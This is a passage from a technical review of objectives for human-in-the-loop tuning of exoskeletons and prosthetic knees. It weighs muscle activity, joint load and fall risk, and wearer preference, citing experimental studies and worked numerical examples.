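| Person | Settings from CMA-ES | Settings from Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% lower | 32% lower |
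| 2 | 12% higher | 19% higher |
| 3 | 89% higher | 44% higher |
| 4 | 3% higher | 21% higher |

Only the first person, who already had experience with the exoskeleton, benefited in this comparison. The tuned settings usually did better than the exoskeleton with its assistance off, so the torque was helping, but in three people it did not make up for the burden of wearing the device. Those three tended to change their stride whenever the torque changed, and the researchers think this may have disturbed the search. Two of them also found a standard, untuned torque profile more comfortable because the tuned torque came on abruptly.

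The quick measurements did not make the whole session short either. In a preliminary test with one man, Bayesian optimization tried 61 settings in about an hour, although it had found the best one by the 20th. CMA-ES took an hour and a half to try 80. According to Xu and colleagues, Zhang's team needed 64 minutes of walking to tune four settings using breath measurements. The comparison is rough because Xu and colleagues had people rest for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of walking. But the total time depends on how many settings an algorithm tries before it stops, as well as on how long each measurement takes.

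A designer who measures more than one muscle also has to choose how much weight to give each. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a computer search to do this in *Selection of Muscle-Activity-Based Cost Function*. One healthy person walked with an ankle exoskeleton under nine combinations of speed, slope and load, trying ten assistance patterns in each. The computer then searched for the weights on four lower-leg muscles that made the patterns differ most in cost. The average weight was 0.95 for the soleus, the deep calf muscle that pushes the foot down, and between 0.10 and 0.15 for each of the other two calf muscles and the shin muscle. The team then checked the resulting cost in optimization experiments with four people.

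Weights chosen this way help an algorithm distinguish settings despite noise. But they favour the muscle that responds most to the device, which may not be the one that tires first or uses the most energy. A shin muscle that was slowly tiring would barely affect the score.

### Muscles and moments that go unrecorded

Muscle activity and energy use sometimes improve together. *Improving Walking Economy With an Ankle Exoskeleton Prior to Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2022) reports that one ankle assistance pattern reduced energy use by 17 percent and soleus activity by 41 percent compared with zero torque. But a device can also relax the muscle under the electrode while other muscles work harder, or relax it for only part of the stride.

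*Neuromechanics and Energetics of Walking With an Ankle Exoskeleton* (Shafer, Philius and colleagues, 2021) documents such a case. The exoskeleton's controller simulated a calf muscle with a reflex, and the device applied half the torque this virtual muscle would have produced. Nine young adults practised for 25 minutes, then walked for seven minutes with each of eight reflex settings and with zero torque.

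With the device on, the calf muscles were generally less active from 15 to 60 percent of the way through the stride, while the leg was supporting the body and pushing off. But they were much more active during the rest of the stride, and the shin muscle, which pulls against them, also worked harder. Looking only at the 15 to 60 percent range would therefore have made the device seem successful. Over the whole stride, the summed average activity of four ankle muscles was higher at every setting than with zero torque. The increase was statistically significant at three settings, and no setting saved energy.

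Timing was probably part of the reason. The torque began 5 to 10 percent of the way through the stride, while the most successful ankle devices start theirs at 20 percent or later. The wearers also stiffened their ankles by tensing opposing muscles at the same time, as people often do with an unfamiliar machine. More practice might have reduced this, though Shafer and colleagues also consider it possible that nobody could learn to use this controller well.

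The whole-stride total was a correct warning sign for this device, but it predicted energy use poorly. Changes in the total explained only 10.4 percent of the variation in metabolic rate changes. The outer calf muscle alone explained 39 percent, so adding muscles with equal weights made the estimate worse. All the electrodes were on the lower leg, although the wearers' knee and hip movements also changed. Similarly, when overhead workers wore the arm exoskeleton, muscles elsewhere in the body may have used the extra energy while the shoulders rested.

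### Activity that keeps a joint steady

Lower muscle activity can also have a drawback, because muscles stiffen the joints they cross. This may help explain the overestimate that *Why inverse simulations overestimate optimal ankle exoskeleton assistance* (Luis, Gutierrez-Farewik and Afschrift, 2026) investigates. The study used recordings of eight people walking without a device and simulated an ideal exoskeleton that supplied anything from none to all of the ankle moment. The simulation kept every movement as recorded and calculated the muscle activations with the smallest sum of squares that could produce it.

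Average activation was lowest when the exoskeleton supplied about 60 percent of the ankle moment, and energy use was lowest at about 80 percent. In experiments with real devices, people save the most energy at roughly 40 to 50 percent.

The simulated optimum falls short of 100 percent because one of the two main calf muscles, the gastrocnemius, also helps to bend the knee. The other, the soleus, crosses only the ankle, so an exoskeleton can take over its work completely. The gastrocnemius has to keep pulling to bend the knee, which also pushes the foot down. With enough assistance, this push and the exoskeleton's torque together exceed what the ankle needs, and the shin muscle has to work against them. Making another knee-bending muscle 50 percent stronger in the simulation relieved the gastrocnemius and raised the best level of assistance, while making it 50 percent weaker lowered that level.

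This does not explain why real people do best with even less assistance. Luis and colleagues suggest that the missing factor is ankle stiffness, the joint's resistance to being bent. In unassisted walking, the soleus supplied about 55 percent of the simulated ankle's stiffness. At high levels of assistance, the soleus was almost inactive, and the ankle's stiffness while the foot was on the ground fell by about half. The simulation did not penalize this loss of stiffness. People keep the soleus partly active even after long training with an exoskeleton, perhaps because a slack ankle would give way more easily on uneven ground.

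Keeping the movements fixed is probably not the main source of the error. Luis and colleagues point to a simulation by Nguyen and colleagues in which the walker's movements could change. The best peak torque in that simulation was still 1.5 newton-metres per kilogram, about twice what works best in experiments. The stiffness explanation is a hypothesis, since no experiment has yet measured how ankle stiffness changes with the level of assistance.

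An algorithm tuning a real device has an advantage over the simulation because it measures the muscle activity the wearer actually maintains. But if a setting led the wearer to relax a muscle that had been steadying the ankle, the algorithm would count the drop in activity as an improvement.

### More muscles and better weights

One way to address the problem of unrecorded muscles is to record more of them. *Optimization of Exoskeleton Assistance Function Based on Physics-Guided Dynamic Fusion Model* (2026) shows why this can help. An optimization based on muscle signals reduced the total activity of a group of thigh muscles by 49 percent compared with no exoskeleton. The largest difference between the tuned profile and a conventional one was in the muscles that straighten the knee. The researchers suspect that the conventional torque came at the wrong time and forced those muscles to steady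 the leg. An electrode on the rectus femoris alone, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, would have missed much of this.

Adding electrodes also makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If each signal had a 3 percent chance of being unusable, and failures were independent, all seven muscles that McDonald and colleagues recorded would give usable signals in about 81 percent of people. With 14 muscles, the figure would fall to about 65 percent. A laboratory can discard a participant's data, but a device for daily use would have to keep working when an electrode slipped. Skin electrodes also cannot reliably record some deep muscles, including the main ones that lift the thigh.

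The other reply is to weight the muscles better, most simply by their volumes. When Shafer and colleagues did this, their muscle total explained only 13.3 percent of the variation in energy use, up from 10.4 percent. *Human-in-the-loop optimization of wearable device parameters* did much better by fitting the weights to measured energy use. Its score combines the strength of the signals from four muscles in each leg with how consistently the muscles work together from one minute to the next. It explained 82 percent of the variation in energy use among the ten people whose data produced the weights, and 64 percent among nine others. But those people were changing their step frequency without wearing a device, so the weights might not suit an exoskeleton that alters which muscles do the work. They also walked at each frequency for five minutes in the first group and three in the second, which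 gave up most of the speed that makes muscle signals attractive.

Fitting the weights to energy use also defeats the original argument for minimizing muscle activity. The better the weights fit, the closer the algorithm's settings will be to those that minimize energy use measured with a breathing mask, including settings that save energy by overworking one muscle. To prevent fatigue, a designer would need to fit the weights to how long people can continue before a muscle fails, which none of these experiments measured.

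## The case for reducing injury: joint load and falls

A tired person can rest and recover, but worn cartilage does not grow back, and an older person who breaks a hip in a fall may never walk as well again. People who put injury first therefore want a machine to protect an arthritic knee, a worker's back or an unsteady walker, even if the wearer has to use more energy.

Reducing joint load can conflict with reducing energy use. People with arthritis on the inner side of a knee can reduce the load there by leaning their trunk over that leg as they step on it. According to *Off-axis biomechanical alterations and related interventions in medial knee osteoarthritis* (2026), a short review, leaning this way may also use more energy and have uncertain effects on other joints. An algorithm that minimized energy use would steer people away from leaning.

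Many people might benefit. Holden, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Provision of knee bracing for knee osteoarthritis (PROP OA)* that about 365 million adults have painful knee osteoarthritis, in which the cartilage that cushions the joint breaks down.

### A smaller moment with a larger force

The joint moment is the easiest target for a machine meant to protect a joint, because a laboratory can calculate it without modelling any muscles. But reducing the moment may not reduce the contact force, which can rise while the moment falls if the wearer tenses opposing muscles.

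In the earlier example, the knee needed 50 newton-metres, which the front muscles could supply alone by pulling with 1,000 newtons. Suppose an exoskeleton supplies 15 newton-metres, leaving 35 for the walker. If the walker relaxes, the front muscles need to pull with only 700 newtons. But a nervous walker might tense the back muscles with 300 newtons, and the front muscles would then have to pull with 1,000 again to overcome them. The muscle force pressing the bones together would rise by 30 percent, from 1,000 to 1,300 newtons, even though the walker's own moment had fallen by 30 percent.

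For knee arthritis, researchers usually calculate a sideways moment called the knee adduction moment, because the disease most often affects the inner half of the joint. When a person stands on one leg during a step, the ground pushes up along a line that passes to the inside of the knee. This tends to bow the knee outwards and presses its inner surfaces together. The moment is the size of the push multiplied by the distance from its line to the centre of the knee. A push of 800 newtons passing 4 cm to the inside gives 32 newton-metres. Turning the toes in or out moves the line, so it can change the moment.

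Torsij (2025), in *Altering the Foot Progression Angle During Gait*, explains why the adduction moment is an imperfect guide to the load on the knee. Muscles that cross the knee compress both halves of the joint, and the moment barely reflects that compression. Torsij had 14 healthy adults walk with their toes turned in or out by 5 or 10 degrees and used a computer model to estimate the force on the inner half of the knee. This force peaks twice in each step. Changes in the moment explained 82 percent of the variation in how much the first peak changed when the toes were turned out by 10 degrees, but only 44 percent for the second peak when they were turned in by 5 degrees.

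No single foot angle suited everyone. At each person's best angle, the first peak fell by an average of 0.22 times body weight. Torsij chose that angle because it gave the lowest first peak in the same recordings, so part of this reduction is probably luck. The second peak, which was not used to choose the angle, fell by a similar amount, though this reduction was only just statistically significant.

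Knee moments were a better guide to contact force in *Alterations in Muscle Coordination to Reduce Knee Joint Loading* (2025), a simulation of people with limb loss. Changes in the moments explained at least 90 percent of the variation in contact force during level walking. However, the simulation used a formula to divide the work among the muscles, and a real walker who feels unsteady may tense them more than the formula predicts.

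Direct measurement would settle the matter, but it requires a force sensor inside the knee. Kutzner, Trepczynski and colleagues (2013), in *Knee Adduction Moment and Medial Contact Force*, used readings from nine people with artificial knees that contained such sensors, but very few people have these implants. For everyone else, researchers can improve the model by adding muscle signals. Miller, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *How peak knee loads are affected by changing the mass*, recorded signals from nine leg muscles. They then used a computer to search for muscle activity that stayed close to the recordings and reproduced the measured joint moments without unnecessary effort. Because the electrodes detect when opposing muscles tense together, the estimate can include some of the extra compression of the knee that the joint moment doesn't capture.

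### The weight of the device

Miller and colleagues used this method to find out how a device's own weight affects the knee. Ten healthy adults walked with steel rods strapped to their thighs, shins and feet, and the peaks in knee force rose roughly in proportion to the added weight. The table shows the increase for each 1 percent of body weight added to each leg.

| Where the weight was | First peak in knee force | Second peak |
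|---|---|---|
| Thigh | 1.5% higher | 1.6% higher |
| Shin | 2.1% higher | 0.9% higher |
| Foot | 5.9% higher | 3.0% higher |

The ankle exoskeleton that Slade's team tested outdoors weighed 1.2 kg per leg, or 1.7 percent of a 70 kg person's weight. At these rates, it would raise the first peak by about 4 percent if all its weight were on the shin and 10 percent if it were all on the foot. Its torque would have to lower the peak by more than that to reduce the load on the knee overall.

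Assistance at one joint can also load another. *Biomechanical models in the lower-limb exoskeletons development* (2025), a review, describes a simulation by Yamamoto and colleagues in which an ankle brace that strongly resisted the foot's downward movement increased the force on the knee early in the step. It also describes work by McLain and colleagues suggesting that a powered knee exoskeleton could reduce knee load by taking over some of the muscles' work. These results come from models, and showing that an exoskeleton slows arthritis would require a trial lasting a year or more.

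### Whether a lower load helps the knee

The best evidence that reducing load helps comes from a trial that used no exoskeleton. Scott Uhlrich, Valentina Mazzoli and colleagues taught people with arthritis of the inner knee to walk with a different foot angle. The University of Utah's *New study shows gait retraining could significantly reduce knee pain from osteoarthritis* (2025) describes how they chose each person's angle. In the laboratory, they tested turning the toes in and out by 5 and 10 degrees to find which change reduced that person's knee moment the most. Half of the 68 participants then trained at their best angle, while the others trained at their natural angle as a placebo. Everyone came to six weekly sessions, in which a vibrating device on the shin guided the foot, and practised at home afterwards.

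Rheum Live's *Personalized Walking Pattern May Reduce Knee Osteoarthritis Symptoms, Delay Progression* (2025) reports the one-year results. Pain fell by 1.2 points more in the new-angle group than in the placebo group. Uhlrich compares the benefit to something between ibuprofen and a narcotic painkiller. The peak knee adduction moment fell by an extra 0.26 percent of body weight times height, which is about 3 newton-metres for a 75 kg person who is 1.70 m tall. On magnetic resonance scans, one of two cartilage measurements worsened less in the new-angle group, and the other did not differ between the groups.

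This is good evidence that personalized load reduction can relieve pain, and weaker evidence that it protects cartilage. The evidence applies only to some patients, because the team excluded people whose knee moment did not fall at any of the angles. Earlier trials had included such people and given everyone the same change, which increased the load in some of them.

However, pain relief does not show that the load on a joint has fallen. In *Six-week biofeedback gait retraining programme for people with knee osteoarthritis* (2026), pain and function improved with every kind of training, but only feedback on the walking pattern reduced joint load during walking. Exercise, attention or the expectation of getting better could explain the improvements that occurred without a reduction in load. A designer who wants to protect a knee therefore has to estimate the load as well as ask the wearer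 about pain.

Knee braces have done less well. Holden and colleagues gave advice and exercises to 466 adults with knee osteoarthritis, and braces to half of them. After six months, the brace group had improved by 3.39 points more on a 100-point scale of pain, function and quality of life, which was less than the 8 points the researchers had set as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Pain alone improved by 6.13 points more. The benefits shrank over the year, and some may have come from expectation, since participants knew whether they had a brace.

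The trial is a poor test of load reduction, though. Only some of the braces were designed to shift load from one side of the knee to the other, and physiotherapists chose the braces from an examination and X-rays instead of measuring the load. Load-shifting braces can lower the adduction moment, but by very different amounts. The review *Biomechanical effect of unloader braces for medial osteoarthritis of the knee* (2016) lists an air-filled brace that reduced the peak moment by 26 percent when inflated and 7.6 percent when not. In another experiment in the review, one of three braces had no detectable effect.

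People can also learn to reduce the muscle forces themselves. *Retraining Gastrocnemius Muscle Coordination Reduces Late-Stance Knee Contact Force* (2026) describes people with knee osteoarthritis who used feedback to relax the gastrocnemius, a calf muscle that also crosses the knee. The second peak in knee force fell by 12 percent on average. Of the 13 people who managed to relax the muscle, 11 reduced the second peak, but 8 increased the first. Ten of the 13 had a lower total load over the whole step. An algorithm that minimized only the second peak would have counted some people as successes even though their first peak rose.

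A machine has already used the knee adduction moment as its objective. In *Effects of Subject-Specific Robot-Guided Off-Axis Stepping Training* (2026), people with arthritis stepped on a robotic elliptical trainer that gradually turned their feet while estimating this moment. The procedure quickly found a foot angle that reduced each person's peak moment by at least 10 percent. After they trained at that angle, their peak moment was about 33 percent lower than before training.

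### Back-support devices

A back-support exoskeleton helps a worker straighten up after bending, usually with springs that stretch on the way down. It is meant to reduce the force squeezing the lowest disc of the spine. When a person lifts a box, the weight acts far in front of the spine and the back muscles pull close behind it, so the muscles must pull several times harder than the weight. *Benchmarking commercially available soft and rigid passive back exoskeletons* (2024) cites an ergonomic guideline recommending a squeezing force below 3,400 newtons.

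In *Dissociation between muscle activation, spinal joint load, and subjective perception*, Jung, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested a spring-loaded device weighing 3 kg. Twelve young men lifted a 15 kg box from ankle height to a waist-high table and lowered it again, with and without the device. By a computer model's estimate, the device reduced compression of the lowest disc during lifting by 7.5 percent, from 53.0 to 49.0 newtons per kilogram of body mass. For the average participant, that is a reduction from about 3,870 to 3,580 newtons, which is still above the guideline.

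The men also found the work less tiring, and their upper back muscles were less active. But Jung and colleagues found no detectable correlation between how much each man's muscle activity fell and how much his spinal load fell. They conclude that researchers can't infer spinal load from muscle activity, although most earlier studies of these devices relied on muscle activity.

The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence is limited. With 12 people, the study could have missed a fairly strong link. The model also calculated muscle forces without using the recorded signals, so some of the mismatch may come from the model. The device's maker, Angel Robotics, took part in the study.

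Other devices give results of similar size. *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which back-support exoskeletons reduced spinal compression by 8 to 17 percent, muscle activity by 9 to 28 percent and energy use in repeated lifting by 6 to 17 percent. So on average, a device that protects the back also saves effort. In *The effect of active exoskeleton support with different lumbar-to-hip support ratios* (2024), a powered device reduced peak compression by 4 to 26 percent, depending on how it divided its support between the lower back and the hips and on how people lifted.

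A lower load in each lift may not mean less damage over a working day. *Can back exosuits simultaneously increase lifting endurance and reduce musculoskeletal disorder risk?* mentions two studies in which people could do 11 to 30 percent more lifts with a device. Suppose each lift loads the spine 7.5 percent less, but the worker does 20 percent more of them. If damage is proportional to force, total damage rises by 11 percent. If damage grows with the fourth power of force, so that heavy loads count for much more, total damage falls by 12 percent. Whether the device protects that worker depends on which assumption is closer to the truth and on whether the employer expects more lifting.

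The link between load and injury is also less certain for the back than for the knee. Jung and colleagues regard mechanical load as a main contributor to low back pain, but say that nobody has established a clear cause. Trials at work are only beginning. *Practical applicability and effectiveness of passive, back-support exoskeletons in logistics and care* (2026) describes a plan to record the aches and pains of 120 workers over three months, with two-thirds of them using a device. A trial of that length may show whether workers are more comfortable with the device, but it is short for detecting an effect on lasting injury.

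### How to measure steadiness

To make a machine that prevents falls, a designer needs a measure of how steady a person is. Researchers have several, but the ones that are quick to record tend to be only loosely related to falling.

Step variability is the quickest measure of fall risk to collect. It is usually the standard deviation of step width or step time, which sensors on the shoes or legs can record within minutes. Unsteady people often have more variable steps, but some of the variation comes from small corrections that keep a person upright. A stiff device that made every step the same could therefore leave its wearer less able to recover from a trip.

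The margin of stability takes account of where the body is heading. Researchers take the position of the centre of mass, which is the body's balance point, and add an allowance for its speed. They then measure how far the result lies inside the edge of the feet:

margin = edge of the feet − (position + speed ÷ √(g/l))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and l is roughly the length of the leg. Suppose the leg is 1 m long and the balance point is 10 cm behind the toes. If the body is moving forward at 0.2 metres per second, the allowance is 6.4 cm and the margin is 3.6 cm. At 0.4 metres per second, the margin is −2.8 cm, and the person will probably have to take a step. People who are afraid of falling often walk with their feet wide apart, which increases the sideways margin, so a larger margin can be a sign of poor balance.

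Pushing people, or moving the floor under them, directly tests how well they recover their balance. But it needs special equipment, and people who expect a push may brace for it. A trial that records only whether somebody lost their balance gives little information, so each setting needs many trials.

Questionnaires measure how confident people feel about balancing in everyday situations. Confidence matters because people who fear falling avoid going out. But a device could make someone confident without making them safer.

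Counting falls measures the outcome directly, but the counts are unreliable and depend on how people live, since someone who rarely leaves a chair will seldom trip. *Factors leading to falls in transfemoral prosthesis users* (2024) cites surveys in which people with above-knee prostheses fell 1 to 1.8 times in four weeks. In a trial, older users of conventional prosthetic knees reported about three falls in a year, less than a quarter of that rate. Differences in activity and in how people remember and report falls may explain some of the gap.

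### Help that comes before the body's own response

Beck, Shepherd and colleagues (2023), in *Exoskeletons need to react faster than physiological responses to improve standing balance*, measured recovery more precisely. People stood on a platform that suddenly slid backwards, tipping them forward. An algorithm varied the slide distance between trials to find each person's threshold, the distance at which they lost their balance half the time. Without help, the average threshold was 23.3 cm.

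The participants wore the Dephy ExoBoot, the ankle exoskeleton that Sefton's team tested uphill. In some trials, it pushed the front of the foot down with up to 30 newton-metres of torque, starting 68 milliseconds after the platform moved. In others, the same push started after 171 milliseconds. In the rest, it applied a constant 1 newton-metre, which had almost no effect. The order of the trials was random.

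The timings fell on either side of the body's own response. The soleus, a calf muscle, became active after about 101 milliseconds, and the ankle began to push back at about 130. Beck and colleagues expected the later push to work better because it would add to the person's own effort without disturbing the signals that trigger it.

They found the opposite. The early push raised the threshold by 9 percent, while the late one had no detectable effect. The early push moved the pressure under the feet towards the toes sooner, which slowed the body's fall before it gathered speed. By the time the late push began, the body was moving too fast for the same torque to make much difference.

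The early push weakened the natural response slightly. It reduced the stretch of the soleus by 76 percent, but the muscle's first burst of activity fell by only 18 percent. The size of that burst followed the speed of the whole body more closely than anything measured at the ankle, so people still reacted to the fall even though their ankles hardly bent.

An exoskeleton that waited for a muscle signal would start no earlier than about 100 milliseconds after a disturbance, and so would lose most of its advantage. Beck and colleagues recommend triggering the device from the motion of the body instead. Afschrift, van Asseldonk and colleagues (2023) took this approach for walking in *Assisting walking balance using a bio-inspired exoskeleton controller*. Their controller compares the movement of the centre of mass with its movement in steady walking and adds ankle torque in proportion to the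 difference. It supported balance after a disturbance and reduced muscle activity.

The 9 percent gain was measured in nine people standing still on a platform that always moved the same way. Outside the laboratory, a device would have to detect within a few hundredths of a second which way its wearer was falling, and a push in the wrong direction could cause a fall.

An ankle device designed only to save energy might make balance worse. *Effects of passive ankle exoskeletons on neuromuscular function during exaggerated standing sway* (2024) points out that spring-loaded devices can lower energy use while making the calf muscle fibres work at greater lengths and change length more. People rely on signals from those muscles to stay upright. *Passive ankle exoskeleton assistance selectively modulates triceps surae neural control during balance* (2026) raises the same concern. This concern and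 the loss of ankle stiffness in the simulation by Luis and colleagues are reasons to test balance in any device tuned to save energy, but they do not show that such devices cause falls.

### Microprocessor knees

The strongest evidence for putting safety first comes from prosthetic knees. A conventional above-knee prosthesis has a joint that must swing freely for the foot to come forward. If the toe catches, the joint can fold under the user's weight. A microprocessor knee uses sensors and a small computer to adjust the joint's resistance during each step, and some models respond to a stumble. Most microprocessor knees do not drive the leg with a motor.

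Wurdeman, Hafner and colleagues, in *ASsessing Clinical outcomes with microprocEssor kNee uTilization in a K2 population* (2025), randomly assigned 107 people over 65 with limited mobility to a prosthetic knee with or without a microprocessor and followed them for 12 months. People with microprocessor knees reported about one fall and two near-falls, compared with three falls and six near-falls in the other group. The microprocessor group also avoided fewer activities out of fear and took about ten seconds less to stand up from a chair, walk a short distance and sit down again.

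The threefold difference in falls is large, and the falls happened in daily life. But people knew which knee they had and reported their own falls, which could have exaggerated the difference. Some of the researchers work for Hanger Clinic, which fits prostheses, or Ottobock, which makes microprocessor knees. PlainTrial's *Effects of Microprocessor-controlled Prosthetic Knees on Fall-related Health Outcomes* lists a further trial of 100 people, due to finish in February 2027, that will help show whether the result holds.

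The evidence on energy is weaker. Skelly, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Microprocessor-controlled Lower Limb Prosthetics (MCP)*, reviewed the research for the state of Washington. They kept an earlier judgement, based on low-strength evidence, that microprocessor knees reduce the physical and mental effort of walking. *Economic benefits of microprocessor controlled prosthetic knees* (2018) found strong evidence of fewer stumbles and falls but inconclusive evidence of an energy saving. Designers who judged these knees by metabolic rate alone could easily have concluded that they were not worthwhile.

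Feeling safer does not always make people more active. In *Evaluation of activity and function* (2025), 29 people switched to a microprocessor knee for four weeks. Their balance confidence improved and they walked further in two minutes, but motion sensors worn for a week showed no significant change in daily activity. Four weeks may be too short to change habits formed over years of avoiding falls.

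Microprocessor knees also can't reproduce every way a natural leg recovers from a stumble. When a person's foot hits an obstacle, they may lift that foot over it, or put the foot down quickly and clear the obstacle with the other leg. Lifting the foot over takes power at the knee, which a knee without a motor cannot supply. King, Eveld and colleagues (2026) report in *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis* that 54 percent of laboratory stumbles ended in a fall when people used passive prostheses. Able-bodied people did not fall in any of 190 similar stumbles, although they were walking faster. King and colleagues built stumble responses into a motorized knee, and *A preliminary study of the efficacy of bimodal versus unimodal stumble recovery* (2026) compares a knee that can both lift and lower the foot with one that can only lower it.

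Motors may slow ordinary walking. In *Toward personalizing prosthesis prescription* (2025), ten people tried three prosthetic knees at home. In a two-minute test, they walked 12 percent faster with the C-Leg, which has no motor, than with the motorized Power Knee. A designer who optimized walking speed might therefore reject a motor that could one day prevent a fall.

### Whether injury is too slow and rare to optimize

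The main practical objection, raised by Slade and colleagues, is that human-in-the-loop optimization needs an outcome an algorithm can measure, and injuries happen too seldom to provide one. Suppose a person falls three times a year on average with one setting and once a year with another, as in the trial of prosthetic knees. If falls come at random, the person would have a 78 percent chance of getting through a month without a fall on the worse setting and a 92 percent chance on the better one. A month without a fall would therefore be almost no evidence of which setting is safer, and an algorithm might need to compare twenty settings. Changes in cartilage take even longer to measure, and Uhlrich's team waited a year between scans.

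Falls are too rare to guide the tuning of a device for one person, as the objection says, but they can guide a choice between two designs for many people. Among 107 people followed for a year, there were enough falls to show a difference between two kinds of knee.

The foot-angle trial offers a way around the problem when tuning a device. The researchers chose each person's angle in the laboratory using a quick measure, the knee moment, and checked a year later whether it had helped their pain and cartilage. An exoskeleton could be tuned the same way. Slade and colleagues list people with osteoarthritis and workers with strenuous jobs among those who most need this kind of optimization, and they cite a study that tuned a device to reduce trunk-muscle fatigue during lifting. Force calculations are also becoming fast enough to use during movement. *Soft back exosuit controlled by neuro-mechanical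 modeling provides adaptive assistance* (2025) describes a suit that runs a muscle model while the wearer lifts, adapts its help to loads of unknown weight, and reduces compression of the lower spine.

A designer could also treat injury risk as a limit. The algorithm would minimize energy use but reject any setting that raised the estimated knee force above its level without the device. This requires a less accurate estimate than finding the lowest possible force, although an estimate that omitted the force from opposing muscles could still lead the algorithm to accept a harmful setting.

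Balance is further than joint load from being a practical target for optimization. An algorithm could search for the push that most raises the threshold measured by Beck and colleagues, and a harness would make the search safe, but finding the threshold for even one setting takes many trials. A higher threshold on a sliding platform also might not help much when someone trips on a kerb. To find out, a designer would have to count falls in daily life.

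## The case for asking the wearer

A person walking in an exoskeleton can feel how hard they are working, where the straps press, whether a push comes too early and whether they are losing their balance. No instrument records all of these together. Even if one did, somebody would still have to decide how much discomfort is worth a given saving in effort. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats that weighting as an open question. Wearers who choose between settings do the weighting themselves, which is the main argument for making their preference the objective.

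The usual bodily measures are of little use for some machines. Wandercraft's Atalante exoskeleton has 12 motors that move the wearer's impaired legs. The wearer does not have to put effort into walking, so a low metabolic rate does not show that a setting is good. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) recorded energy use in Atalante and found that it gave no information about which steps people preferred.

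Asking also needs no mask, electrodes or cameras, so a wearer could in principle tune a device at home with a phone. The wearer doesn't have to know why a setting feels right. But wearers' choices have to be consistent enough for a machine to follow, and the settings they choose have to benefit them. Researchers have much more evidence about consistency than about benefit.

### Tuning by feel

In self-tuning, the wearer turns an unmarked dial or moves a point on a screen until the assistance feels right. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, tested how reliably people can do this. Twelve novices and 12 people who already knew about the technology, none of them disabled, walked on a treadmill with a powered exoskeleton on each ankle. They adjusted the assistance on a touchscreen showing a blank grid, where moving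 along one axis changed the peak torque and moving along the other changed its timing (University of Michigan, *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, 2022). Nobody told the participants what they were adjusting.

The wearers took 105 seconds on average to settle on a preference. Their preferred peak torques ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres, and their preferred timings from 54.1 to 59.2 percent of the way through the stride. When the same person repeated the search, the standard deviation averaged 1.7 newton-metres for torque and 1.5 percentage points for timing. The range of torques across people was nearly seven times the standard deviation within one person, which is good evidence that people want different amounts of help.

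The range of timings was only about three times the scatter, so people may not differ much in the timing they want at the ankle. In *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need*, an article from the engineering society ASME, Elliott Rouse says that almost everyone in a later experiment wanted the same timing.

Height and weight, which technicians commonly use to set these machines, had no effect on preference. A designer who set the torque from body weight would have given many people more or less help than they wanted. Novices were more consistent about the size of the torque when they walked faster.

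Schäfer and colleagues gave eleven novices a harder task: using a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton. These were when it started pulling the thigh backwards, when that pull peaked, when it switched to pulling forwards, and when the forward pull peaked. The novices took 10.9 minutes on average and at most 16.2, while Ding's team needed 40 minutes of walking to tune two timings using breath measurements. The novices' preferred settings also cut net metabolic rate by 16.6 percent compared with zero torque, though nobody had asked them to save energy.

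People's preferences for the same timing differed by up to 22.5 percent of a stride. They agreed most closely on when the machine should switch from pulling backwards to pulling forwards. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that this timing is the easiest to feel, because a badly timed switch works against the leg's movement.

The way people searched casts doubt on some of the other differences. Everyone began from the same settings, and each person explored only about half the range that the group explored. Some tried timings on only one side of the starting point, so they could not have known whether they would prefer the other side. People's adjustments also did not get smaller over time, as they would if people were closing in on a favourite.

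In 97.5 percent of cases, people also changed only one timing before trying the result, which can keep them from finding the setting they would like best. Suppose a wearer would most like the backward pull to start and peak earlier, but moving either timing alone makes the pull feel abrupt. Someone who changes one timing at a time will reject both changes and keep the original setting. Schäfer and colleagues recommend random starting points if people search alone. They would also consider guidance, such as a minimum number of settings to try or suggestions from an algorithm.

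### Learning a score from choices

In pairwise comparison, the wearer tries two settings and says which is better, and an algorithm uses the answer to choose what to offer next. Tucker and colleagues chose this method because earlier research, on subjects such as web searches and self-driving cars, had found choices more reliable than numerical ratings.

The algorithm assumes that each setting has a hidden score for that wearer, and that the wearer usually chooses the setting with the higher score but sometimes makes a mistake:

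probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)/c))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two settings, and c describes how noisy the choices are. This is the Bradley–Terry model, written with the same logistic curve that Slade's team used to compare energy costs. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and c is 1, the wearer chooses A 73 percent of the time. A more consistent wearer, with c at 0.5, chooses A 88 percent of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same results as 2 and 1. The scores therefore can't be used to compare how much two people like their exoskeletons.

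Suppose the algorithm has to learn whether a wearer likes strong or weak torque, where the one they like scores 1 and the other scores 0. At first it gives each possibility a 50 percent chance. With c at 1, the wearer would choose the torque they like 73 percent of the time. After the wearer chooses strong torque once, the algorithm's estimate of the chance that they like it rises to 73 percent, and a second such choice raises it to 88 percent. If the wearer then chooses weak torque by mistake, the estimate drops back to 73 percent, so one mistaken answer slows the search but doesn't ruin it.

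No wearer could try every setting of a real device, so the Gaussian-process version assumes that similar settings have similar scores. The assumed link between two settings weakens with the distance between them:

link = e^(−θd²)

In this formula, d is the distance between the settings and θ controls how quickly the link weakens with distance. If θ is 1, the link is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5 and only 0.02 at a distance of 2. When a wearer prefers one setting to another, the algorithm raises the predicted scores of the preferred setting and those close to it, and lowers the scores of the other setting and those close to it. It does this by finding a smooth map of scores that makes the wearer's choices probable. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution around that map to describe the remaining uncertainty in each score.

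Tucker's method chooses the next setting to offer by drawing one map at random from those that fit the wearer's choices so far and taking the setting with the highest score on that map. Settings the wearer has not tried have uncertain scores, so they sometimes score highest and get a trial.

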